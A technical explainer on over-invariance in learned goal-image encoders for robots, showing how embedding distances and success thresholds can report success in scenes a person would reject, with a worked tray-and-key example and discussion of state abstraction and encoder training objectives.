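# Over-invariance in learned goal representations

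## How a goal image becomes a report of success

A person can tell a robot what to do with words or with a goal image, a picture of how things should look when the job is done. Goal images suit jobs that are tedious to describe, like laying a table in a certain way, and the person needs little more than a camera to make one. The robot then has to decide whether the view from its own camera matches the goal image. Many systems do this with an encoder, a learned function that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. When the embedding of the current view is close enough to that of the goal image, the robot counts the job as done.

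Over-invariance is a fault in which an encoder gives nearly the same numbers for two scenes that differ in something the person cares about, such as a small object or a colour. The agent then reports success in a scene that nobody asked for. Its own measurements don't reveal the error, because the distance it monitors really is small.

### From picture to verdict

Write g for the goal image, s for the image the agent's camera takes at some moment, and φ for the encoder. The person supplies g and the agent computes φ(g) once, at the start. At every step after that it encodes the current view to get φ(s) and measures how far apart the two lists of numbers lie, usually by the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, that distance with a minus sign in front can serve as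 the reward:

r(s, g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

The reward is zero when the two embeddings coincide and falls as they move apart. To get a yes or a no, the designer picks a number ε, the success threshold:

report success if ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖ < ε

The goal's embedding and the distance together make up the goal representation. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, similarly define a goal as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards it. An embedding alone does not settle what counts as reaching the goal. According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), learning an encoder and then using Euclidean distance as the reward amounts to learning a particular reward function. Whoever trains the encoder therefore also determines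 what counts as success, often without checking what that is.

Designers can use either the graded distance or the verdict as the reward. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a reward given only at the goal is extremely sparse and leaves the agent without guidance on the way, so designers usually use the graded distance instead. *Wish you were here* (2021), a paper on dexterous manipulation, compromises by giving a reward of 1 whenever the distance in the learned space drops below ε, so that more states are rewarded. This helps exploration, but the agent also learns to seek out any state the threshold wrongly admits.

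Newer systems often use the same distance to plan, adding a world model that learns to predict how actions will change the embedding. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a robot samples many short action sequences, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted embedding is nearest the goal's (measured by the sum of absolute differences instead of the Euclidean distance in the formula above). It carries out the first action, then plans again. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses the same scheme with a predictor of up to 8 billion parameters. A planner can act without any ε because it only has to rank its options, but someone still has to judge whether the robot has reached the goal to know when it should stop. Other systems take a written instruction instead of a goal image and use a learned reward model to score the result.

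### Why agents do not compare the pictures directly

The simplest approach is to use no encoder, and an invented example shows the difficulty with this. A camera above a tray produces a 64×64-pixel grey-scale image, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The tray is mid-grey (0.5). On it is a 16×16-pixel mug, which can be on the left or right and dark (0.2) or light (0.8). There may also be a bright 3×3-pixel key (0.9). The person may care about the mug's side, its shade, and whether the key is there. The goal image shows a dark mug on the left and the key.

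| Change from the goal image | Pixels that change | Euclidean distance between the images |
|---|---|---|
| Key missing | 9 | 1.2 |
| Nothing moved, whole picture brighter by 0.05 | 4,096 | 3.2 |
| Mug on the other side | 512 | 6.8 |
| Light mug in place of the dark one | 256 | 9.6 |

Making the lamp slightly brighter changes the image more than twice as much as removing the key. A brightening of 0.019, less than 2% of the scale, changes it as much as removing the key does. Any threshold loose enough to accept the brighter lamp will therefore also accept an image in which the key is missing.

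Real images vary by more than that. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) reports that changing only the sky, which also altered the light indoors, shifted the red channel by 17.5 grey levels and the blue by 2.9 in one house. The red shift is about 7% of a 255-step scale. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) describe an early system that used the reward formula above. They say they avoided pixels because similar arrangements of the world can look extremely different as images.

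Pixel distance is also a poor guide before the agent reaches the goal. *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) plots it over a successful run in which a point agent must get around a wall. For the four seconds before the agent arrives, the distance is noisy but stays at about the same level. After arrival it drops, but never to zero, because no two camera frames match exactly.

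An encoder should help by mapping the dark room and the bright room to nearly the same numbers, but how much it helps depends on the encoder. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) trained agents to find an object in a 3D game world, with people judging the outcome. Using pixel distance as the reward gave 33.0% success. Distance in the space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images, gave 44.0%, and a success measure learned from five examples of the finished state gave 77.8%. A generic encoder with a generic distance therefore improved on pixels by only 11 percentage points. Pixel distance can still be a reasonable choice. Ko, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling*, use it by default to pick the candidate video plan least like earlier failures. The videos they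 compare presumably share most of their lighting and background.

### Invariance, wanted and unwanted

An encoder is invariant to a change if the change leaves the embedding the same, or nearly so. Encoders are useful because of their invariance, which is a fault only in relation to a task. A nuisance is a property that should not affect the verdict in the current task, such as the lamp. A task-relevant feature determines whether the person would call the job done. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this distinction precisely using an oracle, a judge whose answer counts as correct. A change to an image is a nuisance change if the oracle's answer stays the same, and a semantic change if it differs. For a goal image, the natural oracle is the person who took it.

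Whether the key matters therefore depends on the goal. If someone only wants the mug moved, the key doesn't affect whether they accept the tray, so an encoder that drops it works well for them. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) makes this part of the goal by pairing the reference state with a binary mask that marks which coordinates define success. The unmarked coordinates are nuisances for that goal only. Features that do count also have a tolerance, which is how far they can differ from the goal image before the person would reject the result. For example, if the goal is to have the mug on the left, a mug two pixels from its position in the goal image probably still meets it.

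Over-invariance is invariance to a change that matters for the task. It produces collisions, pairs of states that differ in a task-relevant feature but whose embeddings are too close to tell apart. A collision between the goal and some other state tends to end in a false success, a report of success in a state the person would not accept. A carelessly chosen threshold can also produce a false success, even when the embeddings differ clearly. A collision between two states that are both far from the goal produces no false success, though it may leave the agent without a useful reward for a while.

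Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated extreme over-invariance in an image classifier. They built a network that keeps all the information in its input until the last step, where the classifier uses only 1,000 class scores and ignores the other numbers. Because the network is invertible, they could combine the class scores of one picture with the unused numbers of another and compute the image that has both. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. With a gradient search, they got approximately the same result on an ordinary network. Goal encoders usually keep many more numbers than a classifier outputs, so collisions this complete are less likely, but the same mechanism applies. Training preserves the distinctions the objective needs and does not ensure that the network keeps any others.

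The opposite of over-invariance is sensitivity to distractors, which are irrelevant features of the scene that change the embedding. An agent can then fail to report success because a cloud has passed, or earn reward for matching a shadow. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of the usual planning cost, because the embedding also encodes details unrelated to the task.

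Training a model to be less sensitive to irrelevant changes can make it miss relevant ones. In Jacobsen's *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the classifier's output. That result concerns classifiers, not goal encoders, but the same problem arises in the tray example. The missing key, at a distance of 1.2, is a smaller change than the brighter lamp, at 3.2, so training an encoder to ignore every change up to the size of the lamp's will make it ignore the missing key too.

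### A false success on the tray

Suppose an encoder turns each tray image into four numbers. The first two are each 0 or 1 and encode the mug's side and its shade, respectively. The third is 0.1 when the key is there and 0 otherwise. The fourth varies between 0 and 0.15 with the light. The goal image, taken in the dimmest light, has the embedding (0, 0, 0.1, 0). The designer has set ε to 0.3.

The robot begins with a dark mug on the right and no key. The embedding of this scene is (1, 0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1.005 from the goal. Sliding the mug to the left changes the embedding to (0, 0, 0, 0) and reduces the distance to 0.1, so the robot reports success even though there is no key on the tray.

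The reward has the same defect as the verdict. Moving the mug earned about nine-tenths of the available reward, and fetching the key would earn only the last 0.1. A correctly finished tray in the brightest light lies 0.15 from the goal and scores lower than a tray without the key, so the encoder is oversensitive to lighting as well as over-invariant to the key.

False success can occur without a learned encoder. *LeWAM* (2026) shows an episode of a cube-moving task in which the gripper never reaches its goal pose, but the cube stays within 4 cm of its goal position throughout, and a check on the cube alone counts the episode as a success. Adding the gripper to the check excluded such cases. An experimenter can make that correction in a simulator because the true coordinates are available. A robot with only a goal image and a camera depends on whatever information the embedding retains.

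### Where the key gets lost

The tray robot's mistake has more than one possible cause, and the causes have different remedies. In the table, ε stays at 0.3 and the effect of the light stays at up to 0.15, and only how strongly the encoder registers the key varies. A probe is a small model trained to read a property of the scene from frozen embeddings.

| Where the key is lost | Distance when only the key is missing | Can a probe find the key? | Would another ε help? |
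|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | 0 | No | No |
| Encoded, but hardly affects the distance | 0.1 | Yes | No: finished trays already differ by up to 0.15 |
| Lost to the threshold | 0.2 | Yes | Yes: any value between 0.15 and 0.2 |

In practice the first case is often a matter of precision. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) studied a simulated cube-stacking task in which an attempt succeeds only if the robot's hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position. They fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of four encoders and found median errors of 3.2, 3.10, 2.10 and 4.02 cm. The embeddings therefore contain the hand's position, but too imprecisely to determine success, though a more flexible model might recover detail that a linear probe misses. The camera images were detailed enough, because the error fell to 0.14 cm when they trained the first of these encoders with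 hand position as an extra target.

The second case is easier to overlook because a probe can miss it. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs of video frames further apart in the task's true state were also further apart as embeddings. For LeWM, a world model that learns its encoder from scratch, the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.13 on a block-pushing task and 0.00 on a cube task. For DINO-WM, which uses frozen pretrained features, it was 0.70 and 0.46. Yet probes recovered most of the task state accurately from both models' embeddings.

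A linear probe can recover information that barely affects the distance between embeddings. The squared distance is a sum with one term for each of the principal directions, which are the uncorrelated axes along which embeddings vary. On average, direction j contributes 2λⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance along it. A probe can scale up a low-variance direction to read it perfectly, but the distance includes that direction at its original scale, where higher-variance directions outweigh it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports the same pattern in a two-room navigation test. A linear probe located the agent to within 1.72 arena units on average, while the embedding distance did not rise steadily with the true distance.

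A distance that averages over the whole image is especially insensitive to small objects. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planning cost that takes the mean squared difference over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each. Dividing the 64×64 tray image into 256 patches makes each one 4×4 pixels. The key overlaps one to four patches, so at most 1.6% of the average directly reflects it. Encoders of this type mix information between patches, which may spread the key's influence to more of them, but this isn't guaranteed.

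*Planning with the Views* (2026) checked a success threshold against human judgement. Agents had to find the viewpoint from which a target picture was taken, and annotators judged whether the submitted view and the target showed the same place. A limit of 0.5 m and 30° agreed best with the annotators, with an accuracy of 0.920. Precision (the share of reported successes that people accepted) fell to 0.72 at 1 m and 30°, and to below 0.6 at 1 m and 60°, while the looser limits recovered almost no further true successes. These limits apply to camera position and angle, so they can't be used to choose ε for embeddings, but loosening ε may likewise add many false successes and few true ones. In an extreme case, Hara and Suzuki found that with a hand tolerance of 4 cm, many of their trials counted as successes before the robot had moved.

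A planner compares the goal with predicted embeddings, so prediction can add an error separate from any in the goal representation. Hu and colleagues bound how much worse the planner's chosen action sequence can be than the best one available. A better world model reduces only one term of the bound, the one that is zero when prediction is exact, and leaves the term that is zero when embedding distance tracks the task state perfectly.

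## Deciding which differences must count, and why no fixed representation suits every task

The tray robot failed because its encoder gave the key almost no weight, and nobody had asked whether the key mattered. Building a goal representation starts with listing the features of the scene that decide success, with a tolerance for each. To test a feature, the designer can imagine a counterfactual pair, two images of the same scene that differ only in that feature, and ask whether the person would accept both. If not, the feature belongs on the list.

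Suppose someone wants the tray ready by the front door so they can pick up a mug and a key on the way out. Their list might look like this.

| Feature | In the goal image | The person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Key | On the tray | Anywhere on the tray |
| Mug's position | Left edge at pixel 8 | Up to 4 pixels either way |
| Mug's shade | Dark | Either shade |
| Lighting | Dim | Any |
| Mug's cleanliness | Not visible at 64×64 pixels | Clean only |

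The difference in the last row matters, but it isn't visible in the image. No encoder can recover what the camera did not capture, so the robot needs a better camera or the person has to check the mug themselves.

Leaving out a needed entry and adding a needless one cause different errors. The cube-only check in *LeWAM* left out the gripper's pose and so counted a failed episode as a success. Adding the mug's shade to the list above would make the robot reject trays that the person would happily use. The list only has to cover properties that could plausibly differ between one attempt and the next, including any the robot might change by accident, such as by knocking the key onto the floor. Some requirements can't be split into separate features. If either a key or a door card will do, the list needs one entry for the pair. The designer need not write every entry in advance, since a robot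 can learn some from the person's answers and corrections.

### One photograph, eight readings

The photograph can't replace the list, because it doesn't determine which of its features the person wants the robot to reproduce. Take the tray with three two-valued features (the mug's side, its shade, and whether the key is there) and ignore the light. There are 2³ = 8 possible trays. For each feature, the person either needs it to match the photograph or doesn't mind, so the same photograph also has 2³ = 8 readings. If k features must match, 2³⁻ᵏ trays are acceptable, from one tray to all eight.

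Exact matching in a fixed representation implements only one of these readings. Suppose an encoder records the mug's side and shade but not the key. With exact matching, the robot accepts two trays, the one in the photograph and the same tray without the key.

| What must match the photograph | Trays the person accepts | False successes | Good trays the robot rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side, shade and key | 1 | 1 | 0 |
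| Side and shade | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Side and key | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shade and key | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Side | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Shade | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Key | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The robot judges every tray correctly only when the person cares about side and shade and nothing else. An encoder that kept all three features would not cause a false success under any of the eight readings, but under seven of them it would reject between one and seven good trays. If a false success is worse than a wasted attempt, it is safer to keep too many features than too few.

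Adjusting the success threshold ε recovers few of the lost readings. Raising ε never removes a tray from the accepted set, so the readings available from one fixed distance must be nested inside one another. The longest such chain has four members, for example "everything must match", "the key may vary", "the key and the shade may vary" and "anything will do". In general, n features give 2ⁿ readings, and changing ε can produce at most n + 1 of them. For a scene with ten features, that is at most 11 of 1,024 readings.

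The tray encoder from the last section does worse than this limit. Its embedding changes by 1 with the mug's side, by 1 with its shade and by 0.1 with the key. Leaving the light aside, ε = 0.05 requires everything to match, ε = 0.5 lets the key vary, and ε = 2 accepts any tray. No value of ε requires the key to match while letting the mug vary, because any ε large enough to ignore changes in the mug also ignores changes in the key.

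### Why no rule can undo a collision

A better rule than a distance threshold can help with some of this, but not with a collision. Suppose φ(s) = φ(s′), and the person accepts s and rejects s′. Any deterministic rule that uses only the embeddings receives the same input in both cases and gives the same output, so it is wrong about one of them. This is true of both a Euclidean threshold and a neural network of any size trained on the embedding. A randomized rule that reports success with probability p errs on s with probability 1 − p and on s′ with probability p, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. The robot needs information from another source, such as a second camera or a record of having put the key down.

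In practice, φ(s) and φ(s′) are rarely identical. But if camera noise typically moves an embedding much further than the distance between them, a rule based on the embeddings can do little better than if they were identical.

Dropping a feature also reduces the number of success sets that rules can express. An encoder that drops the key sorts the eight trays into four cells of two. A rule has to accept or reject each cell whole, so rules can express only 2⁴ = 16 of the 2⁸ = 256 success sets a person could in principle want. In general, an encoder that sorts N states into M cells allows 2ᴹ of the 2ᴺ possible success sets, and each further merger of two cells halves the number. Merging just two of the eight trays rules out 128 of the 256 sets.

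Dropping the key removes four of the eight readings, the ones that require it. The other four are still available if the comparison can change with the task. With ten two-valued features, dropping one removes 512 of 1,024 readings.

### What an agent may merge, and what it keeps by merging

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied the same question under the name state abstraction, which means merging the states of a task that the agent need not tell apart. They describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward for taking that action and then following a given policy, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for every step it is delayed.

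*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts abstractions into five types according to what merged states must have in common. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) restates the definitions, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises the guarantees. Q-learning, in the last column, is a standard method for estimating Q-values from experience.

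| Type | Merged states must have the same | Best plan over merged states | Q-learning over merged states |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Reward for every action, and chance of moving into each merged group | Optimal in the real task | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_Qπ | Q-values under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_Q* | Q-values under the best policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
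| φ_a* | Best action, and the value of taking it | Optimal | May not converge, but the actions it ranks highest are optimal |
| φ_π* | Best action | Can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

Li and colleagues proved that any abstraction that meets the requirement in one row of the table also meets the requirements in the rows below it. Lower rows therefore have looser requirements and permit more merging.

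The φ_model condition covers more than the immediate reward. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a chain of three states in which the agent is rewarded only for staying in the last one. The first two states both give no reward, but merging them discards the number of steps remaining before the reward, so a model built on the merged states predicts the reward at the wrong times.

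An invented example shows why sharing a best action isn't enough to justify merging two states. A robot can walk to drawer X, which holds a prize of 10, or to drawer Y, which holds a prize of 1 and pays a bonus of 0.1 for the shorter walk. The best action at either drawer is to open it, so φ_π* can merge them. If the merged drawer takes the average prize, 5.5, then walking to X appears to be worth 5.5 and walking to Y 5.6. The robot goes to Y and, ignoring discounting, collects 1.1 instead of 10.

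For goal-reaching tasks, the natural reward is 1 for every step in which the scene is as the person wants it. With γ = 0.9, a finished tray that the robot leaves alone is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and an unfinished tray is worth at most 9. Because these values differ, the first four types of abstraction never merge a finished tray with an unfinished one. φ_π* can merge them if, for example, the key has fallen down a drain, because waiting is then as good as any other action, and waiting is also the best action once the tray is finished.

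All of these definitions depend on the reward, either directly or through the Q-values. In Abel's motivating example, an agent has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit spanning the far end. Its sideways position makes no difference, so an abstraction can keep only the distance along the hall and reduce N×M states to M. If the goal is instead one particular square, the sideways position also determines whether the agent has arrived, so the same abstraction produces collisions.

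### Abstractions that fail when the task changes

Lehnert and Littman's column world is a similar case. An agent on a 3×3 grid earns a reward by entering the right-hand column. Merging each column into one state gives a three-state model that correctly predicts every future reward for any sequence of actions. This model is more general than an abstraction that only predicts the value of one policy, but it still depends on the reward. If only the top cell of the right-hand column gave a reward, the same merger would combine that cell with two that give none. Lehnert and Littman conclude that such representations suit a new task only if it preserves the equivalences between states from the old one.

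Han and Tschiatschek (2021), in *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features*, tested what happens when an abstraction built for one task is reused for a task with different rewards. Their agent moves through rooms joined by doors, picks up keys and stars, and uses keys to open doors. For two comparison methods, they solved a source task, merged states with similar Q-values, and planned a target task over the merged states. One method required similar Q-values for all actions, and the other only for a shared best action. In one test, the source task rewarded picking up a star and the target task rewarded picking up a key. In another, the tasks overlapped, with rewards for keys and doors in the source and for doors and stars in the target. Planning was worse with both kinds of abstraction when the source and target rewards differed. This is expected when states are merged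 by their Q-values in the source task, since an agent that only wants stars may have no reason to distinguish two states that differ only in a key.

Han and Tschiatschek's own method merged states according to where the agent's skills would take it and which features it would collect on the way, without using a reward. It performed well in all the tests, and it guarantees near-optimal planning for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. But they assumed the list of features (key, door and star) at the outset, so a task that depended on the colour of the star would fall outside the guarantee. Using the method therefore doesn't require knowing the task in advance, but it does require knowing which properties future tasks could depend on.

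The experiment by Walsh and colleagues is more about the loosest type of abstraction than about a change of reward. Their grid world had four variables (X, Y, a colour and a counter), and the source and target tasks differed in how many values the colour and the counter could take. Their algorithm solved a sample of source tasks, found which variables each type of abstraction needed, and reused those variables in the target tasks.

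| Type | Variables kept | Plan in the target tasks |
|---|---|---|
| φ_Q* | Colour, Y and X | Optimal |
| φ_a* | Y and X | Optimal |
| φ_π* | X | Suboptimal |

Every representation drops the counter because the action that changes it always carries the same penalty. The penalty for changing colour depends on the current colour, so colour affects Q-values, but apparently the best policy never uses that action. Keeping only X compresses the task about as much as keeping X and Y, but it ruins the plan.

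When combining source tasks, Walsh and colleagues cautiously count a variable as relevant if any source task needed it. They warn that the result may still be insufficient if there are few source tasks or the target task is unusual. Choosing an encoder for a range of goals carries the same two risks.

### Where tolerances fit

Exact equality is too strict for most real scenes. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) analysed merging states whose optimal Q-values differ by at most δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² compared with the best one. Since no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total, the bound is uninformative once δ reaches (1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.9, that threshold is 0.05, while Q-values can be as high as 10. Actual losses can be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but it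 gives a useful guarantee only when the differences in value are small.

A tolerance in value also doesn't correspond to a fixed tolerance in centimetres. In Hara and Suzuki's cube-stacking task, a few millimetres decided the outcome when the hand's error was near its 2 cm limit, while larger movements elsewhere presumably mattered much less.

The tolerance can't be trained into the encoder by having it merge any two states that the person would regard as close enough, because closeness isn't transitive. A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C. Abel marks the approximate abstractions as lacking transitivity. The mug's left edge can be anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 48. If positions within 4 pixels of each other always share an embedding, then 0 matches 4, 4 matches 8, and so on up to 48, and the encoder loses the mug's position altogether.

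Rounding solves that problem but may make the robot reject a mug that is one pixel from where it should be. If the encoder sorts positions into bins of four pixels, for example, positions 3 and 4 fall into different bins. It is better for the encoder to keep the position and for the comparison with the goal image to apply the tolerance, because the tolerance is then measured from the position the person chose.

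### Similar in what respect?

Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem is an obstacle to building an all-purpose measure of how alike two scenes are without a list of features. As Blumson states it in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, any two different things have as many predicates (yes-or-no descriptions) in common as any other two. If resemblance meant the number of shared descriptions, everything would resemble everything else equally.

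For the tray, the proof only requires counting predicates. Each predicate corresponds to the set of trays that satisfy it, so eight trays allow 2⁸ = 256 predicates. The predicates true of both the goal tray and any one other tray correspond to the sets that contain both. Each of the remaining six trays can be in or out of such a set, which gives 2⁶ = 64 shared predicates. The goal tray therefore shares as many predicates with a tray that lacks only the key as with a tray on which everything is different.

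That seems absurd because we normally count only three features, and by that count the first pair agree on two and the second pair on none. But other sets of three features identify every tray just as well. For example, we could keep the mug's side and shade but replace "the key is there" with "the key is there exactly when the mug is on the left". Moving the mug then changes two features, while moving the mug and taking away the key changes only one, the reverse of the ordinary count. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary features, though people's purposes do.

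The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented an odd predicate of this kind, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations don't favour one description over the other. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as examples of one type of relativity, which comes from logic and language.

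Goodman also argued that calling two things similar means very little until one states the respect in which they are similar. The philosopher Quine (1969) considered measuring similarity by counting the sets that two things share, but rejected this because any two things belong together to any number of sets. Counting shared properties works better only if we have already settled what counts as a property, and he thought that task unpromising.

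The encyclopaedia article *Ugly duckling theorem* quotes a 1993 argument that the respects in which two objects are compared vary with the context and the task, so there is no single answer to how similar they are. In its example, a barber's pole can be more similar to a zebra than a horse is, if stripes are given enough weight.

Blumson lists three ways to avoid the absurd conclusion. One can question what the theorem assumes about infinity, accept only a sparse set of genuine properties, or deny that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. The first doesn't help with camera images, because a 64×64 image with 256 grey levels has only finitely many possible values. The other two require choosing which properties count and how much weight each gets. For a learned encoder, the training data and objective determine that choice. A learned distance therefore works well for a task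 because of which properties it counts and how it weights them, and another task may need a different choice. The theorem is not evidence that learned distances are useless, because no encoder gives all properties equal weight.

### Three replies

One objection to the counting argument is that real tasks are not arbitrary sets. Nobody is likely to ask for "a dark mug on the left with a key, or else a light mug on the right without one", and most of the 256 success sets are at least as strange. This is a good objection to the figure of 16 out of 256, but it doesn't answer the eight-readings argument, because most of those readings are ordinary requests such as "leave my key on the tray", "use the dark mug" and "put the mug on the left".

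The objection does show that a designer who knows the family of tasks can drop whatever none of them needs. How much the designer can drop depends on the size of the family. If each task has a 5% chance of needing a given feature, independently of the others, the chance that none of 50 tasks needs it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even lighting, the standard example of a nuisance, determines whether the agent has succeeded when the goal image shows a room with the lamp on. Vision tasks also differ in which changes an encoder should ignore.

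Another reply is to keep every distinction between states and let each task choose its own comparison. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term ground representation for one that gives distinct states distinct representations. With such a representation, some rule can in principle separate any possible set of success states from the rest. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates a related standard result for agents that see only part of the world. An agent that has an exact probability distribution over the hidden states and knows how the world works has enough information to compute the best achievable value for any reward defined on those states.

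Someone still has to choose the comparison, and the goal image can't do it. A rule whose only inputs are φ(s) and φ(g) gives the same verdict for all eight readings of the photograph, however much φ keeps. To pick one of them the robot needs three more bits of information, one for each feature, and those bits are the list. One way to supply them is with weights in the distance:

d(s, g)² = Σᵢ wᵢ (φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(g))²

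The four numbers in the tray embedding stand for side, shade, key and light. Weights of (0, 0, 100, 0) give a distance of 1 when the key is missing and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the mug. Weights of (1, 1, 100, 0) require side, shade and key to match and ignore the light. Changing the weights lets one encoder serve all eight readings. The binary mask in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* works the same way, with weights of 0 and 1. But this is simple here because each feature has its own number, and a learned encoder usually spreads a feature over many numbers and mixes it with others.

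Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Vereecken and colleagues describe transfer of behaviour between tasks in terms of how much the tasks' abstract states overlap. The more distinctions a representation makes, the fewer states in a new task will match one the agent has already dealt with. Kim argues that a latent state is better when it preserves what its purpose requires and discards what interferes, not simply when it preserves more. He points out that several control systems have moved away from reconstructing pixels because reconstruction uses limited capacity on details that don't affect actions. His paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own, but its point about capacity applies to any encoder of fixed size.

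The simplest version of this proposal keeps everything and compares embeddings by Euclidean distance, which brings back sensitivity to nuisances. Pixel distance on the tray had this fault because the raw image keeps everything the camera recorded. A learned embedding can have it too. Suppose the key changes one number in the embedding by 1, and a brighter lamp changes each of 100 others by 0.1. The lamp then adds 100 × 0.1² = 1 to the squared distance, as much as the key does. For a fixed goal image, a threshold can separate good scenes from bad ones only if every scene the person would accept lies closer to the goal than every scene they would reject. The more nuisances an encoder keeps, the harder it is for Euclidean distance to satisfy that condition, even though the embedding contains all the information needed for a correct verdict.

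## Choosing an encoder trained on images

The tray encoder had one number for each feature. Designers rarely have such an encoder and usually take one already trained on a large collection of images for no particular task. Which features it keeps depends on its training signal, the quantity that training tries to improve. Some encoders learn by rebuilding images, some by matching altered copies of the same image, and some by matching images to captions. Each signal can make an encoder lose different features, so a designer who knows which features matter can rule out some encoders before running any tests.

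### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the image from its embedding. Training usually reduces the sum of the squared differences between the original's pixels and the copy's. This sum is the square of the pixel distance from the first section, so small objects have little effect on it either.

Leaving the key out of a rebuilt tray image makes nine pixels wrong by 0.4 each, for a total squared error of 9 × 0.16 = 1.44. Making the whole image too bright by 0.03, which most people wouldn't notice, gives a larger error of 4,096 × 0.0009 = 3.7. A decoder with no information about a feature minimizes its error by painting in the average. Suppose that the mug's side, its shade and the key each take their two values equally often, and that the lamp makes the picture 0.03 brighter or darker than usual. Leaving one feature out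 of the embedding then gives the following errors.

| Feature left out | Average squared error per image |
|---|---|
| Mug's shade | 256 × 0.3² = 23.0 |
| Mug's side | 512 × 0.15² = 11.5 |
| Lamp | 4,096 × 0.03² = 3.7 |
| Key | 9 × 0.2² = 0.36 |

An encoder with room for only three of these features keeps the lamp and drops the key, so it is oversensitive to the lamp, which is a nuisance, and over-invariant to the key, which matters. An object with the key's contrast would have to cover about 92 pixels, nearly a 10×10 square, to have as much weight as the lamp. If the key appears in only one training image in twenty, the penalty for leaving it out falls to 0.07.

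A longer embedding may not help, because some autoencoders also penalise the information they store. Nair and colleagues, whose early system used embedding distance as its reward, trained a β-VAE. A β-VAE maps each image to a small cloud of possible embeddings, and training adds a penalty, multiplied by a constant β, for clouds that differ from one fixed bell curve. Their decoder used cross-entropy, a different measure of pixel error. For images of the tray, recording whether a key is present lowers this error by 0.92 per image if the key is there half the time and always in the same spot. Recording any fact that is true half the time adds a penalty of at least 0.69β. With β = 1, the reduction in error can exceed the penalty. With β = 2, the penalty is at least 1.39, so training favours an embedding that leaves out the key, however many numbers the embedding has.

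In reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), a method from Nair and colleagues, a robot first moves at random and collects images, which train the β-VAE. It then practises without human help by drawing random embeddings from the β-VAE and trying to reach each one as a goal. The training images are a weak point for a task like the tray, because a robot arm moving at random will seldom pick up a key. The key may therefore lie in the same place in almost every image, and a decoder can then reproduce it without any information from the embedding. Nair and colleagues kept training the β-VAE on images from later practice, because an improving robot reaches states that were missing from the earlier images. But the practice goals also come from the β-VAE. If its embeddings don't record the key, the robot never sets itself the goal of fetching one, and so is unlikely to produce the images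 that would correct the encoder.

World models also lost small objects. Dreamer, an agent from the same period, learned a predictive model of its surroundings by reconstructing camera images, and then learned to act inside that model. Okada and Taniguchi (2020), in *Dreaming*, found that small or thin objects were often missing or misplaced in the reconstructed images, and called this object vanishing. They blamed the same imbalance as in the table, since errors on a small object are tiny beside errors on everything else, including uninformative textures. They removed the decoder and used a contrastive objective instead, which trained the model to tell embeddings of different moments apart. With this change alone, the average score rose from 8 to 115 on one reaching task and from 169 to 304 on inserting a millimetre-sized connector into a socket, but it fell on the three other tasks where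 they thought vanishing objects mattered most. The two scores reached 868 and 629 once they also cropped the training images at random and used a separate, simpler model to predict later embeddings during contrastive training. Scores varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation for the connector task was 391). The simulator supplied the reward, so the experiment tested whether the agents could act on small objects, not whether they could recognise a finished task.

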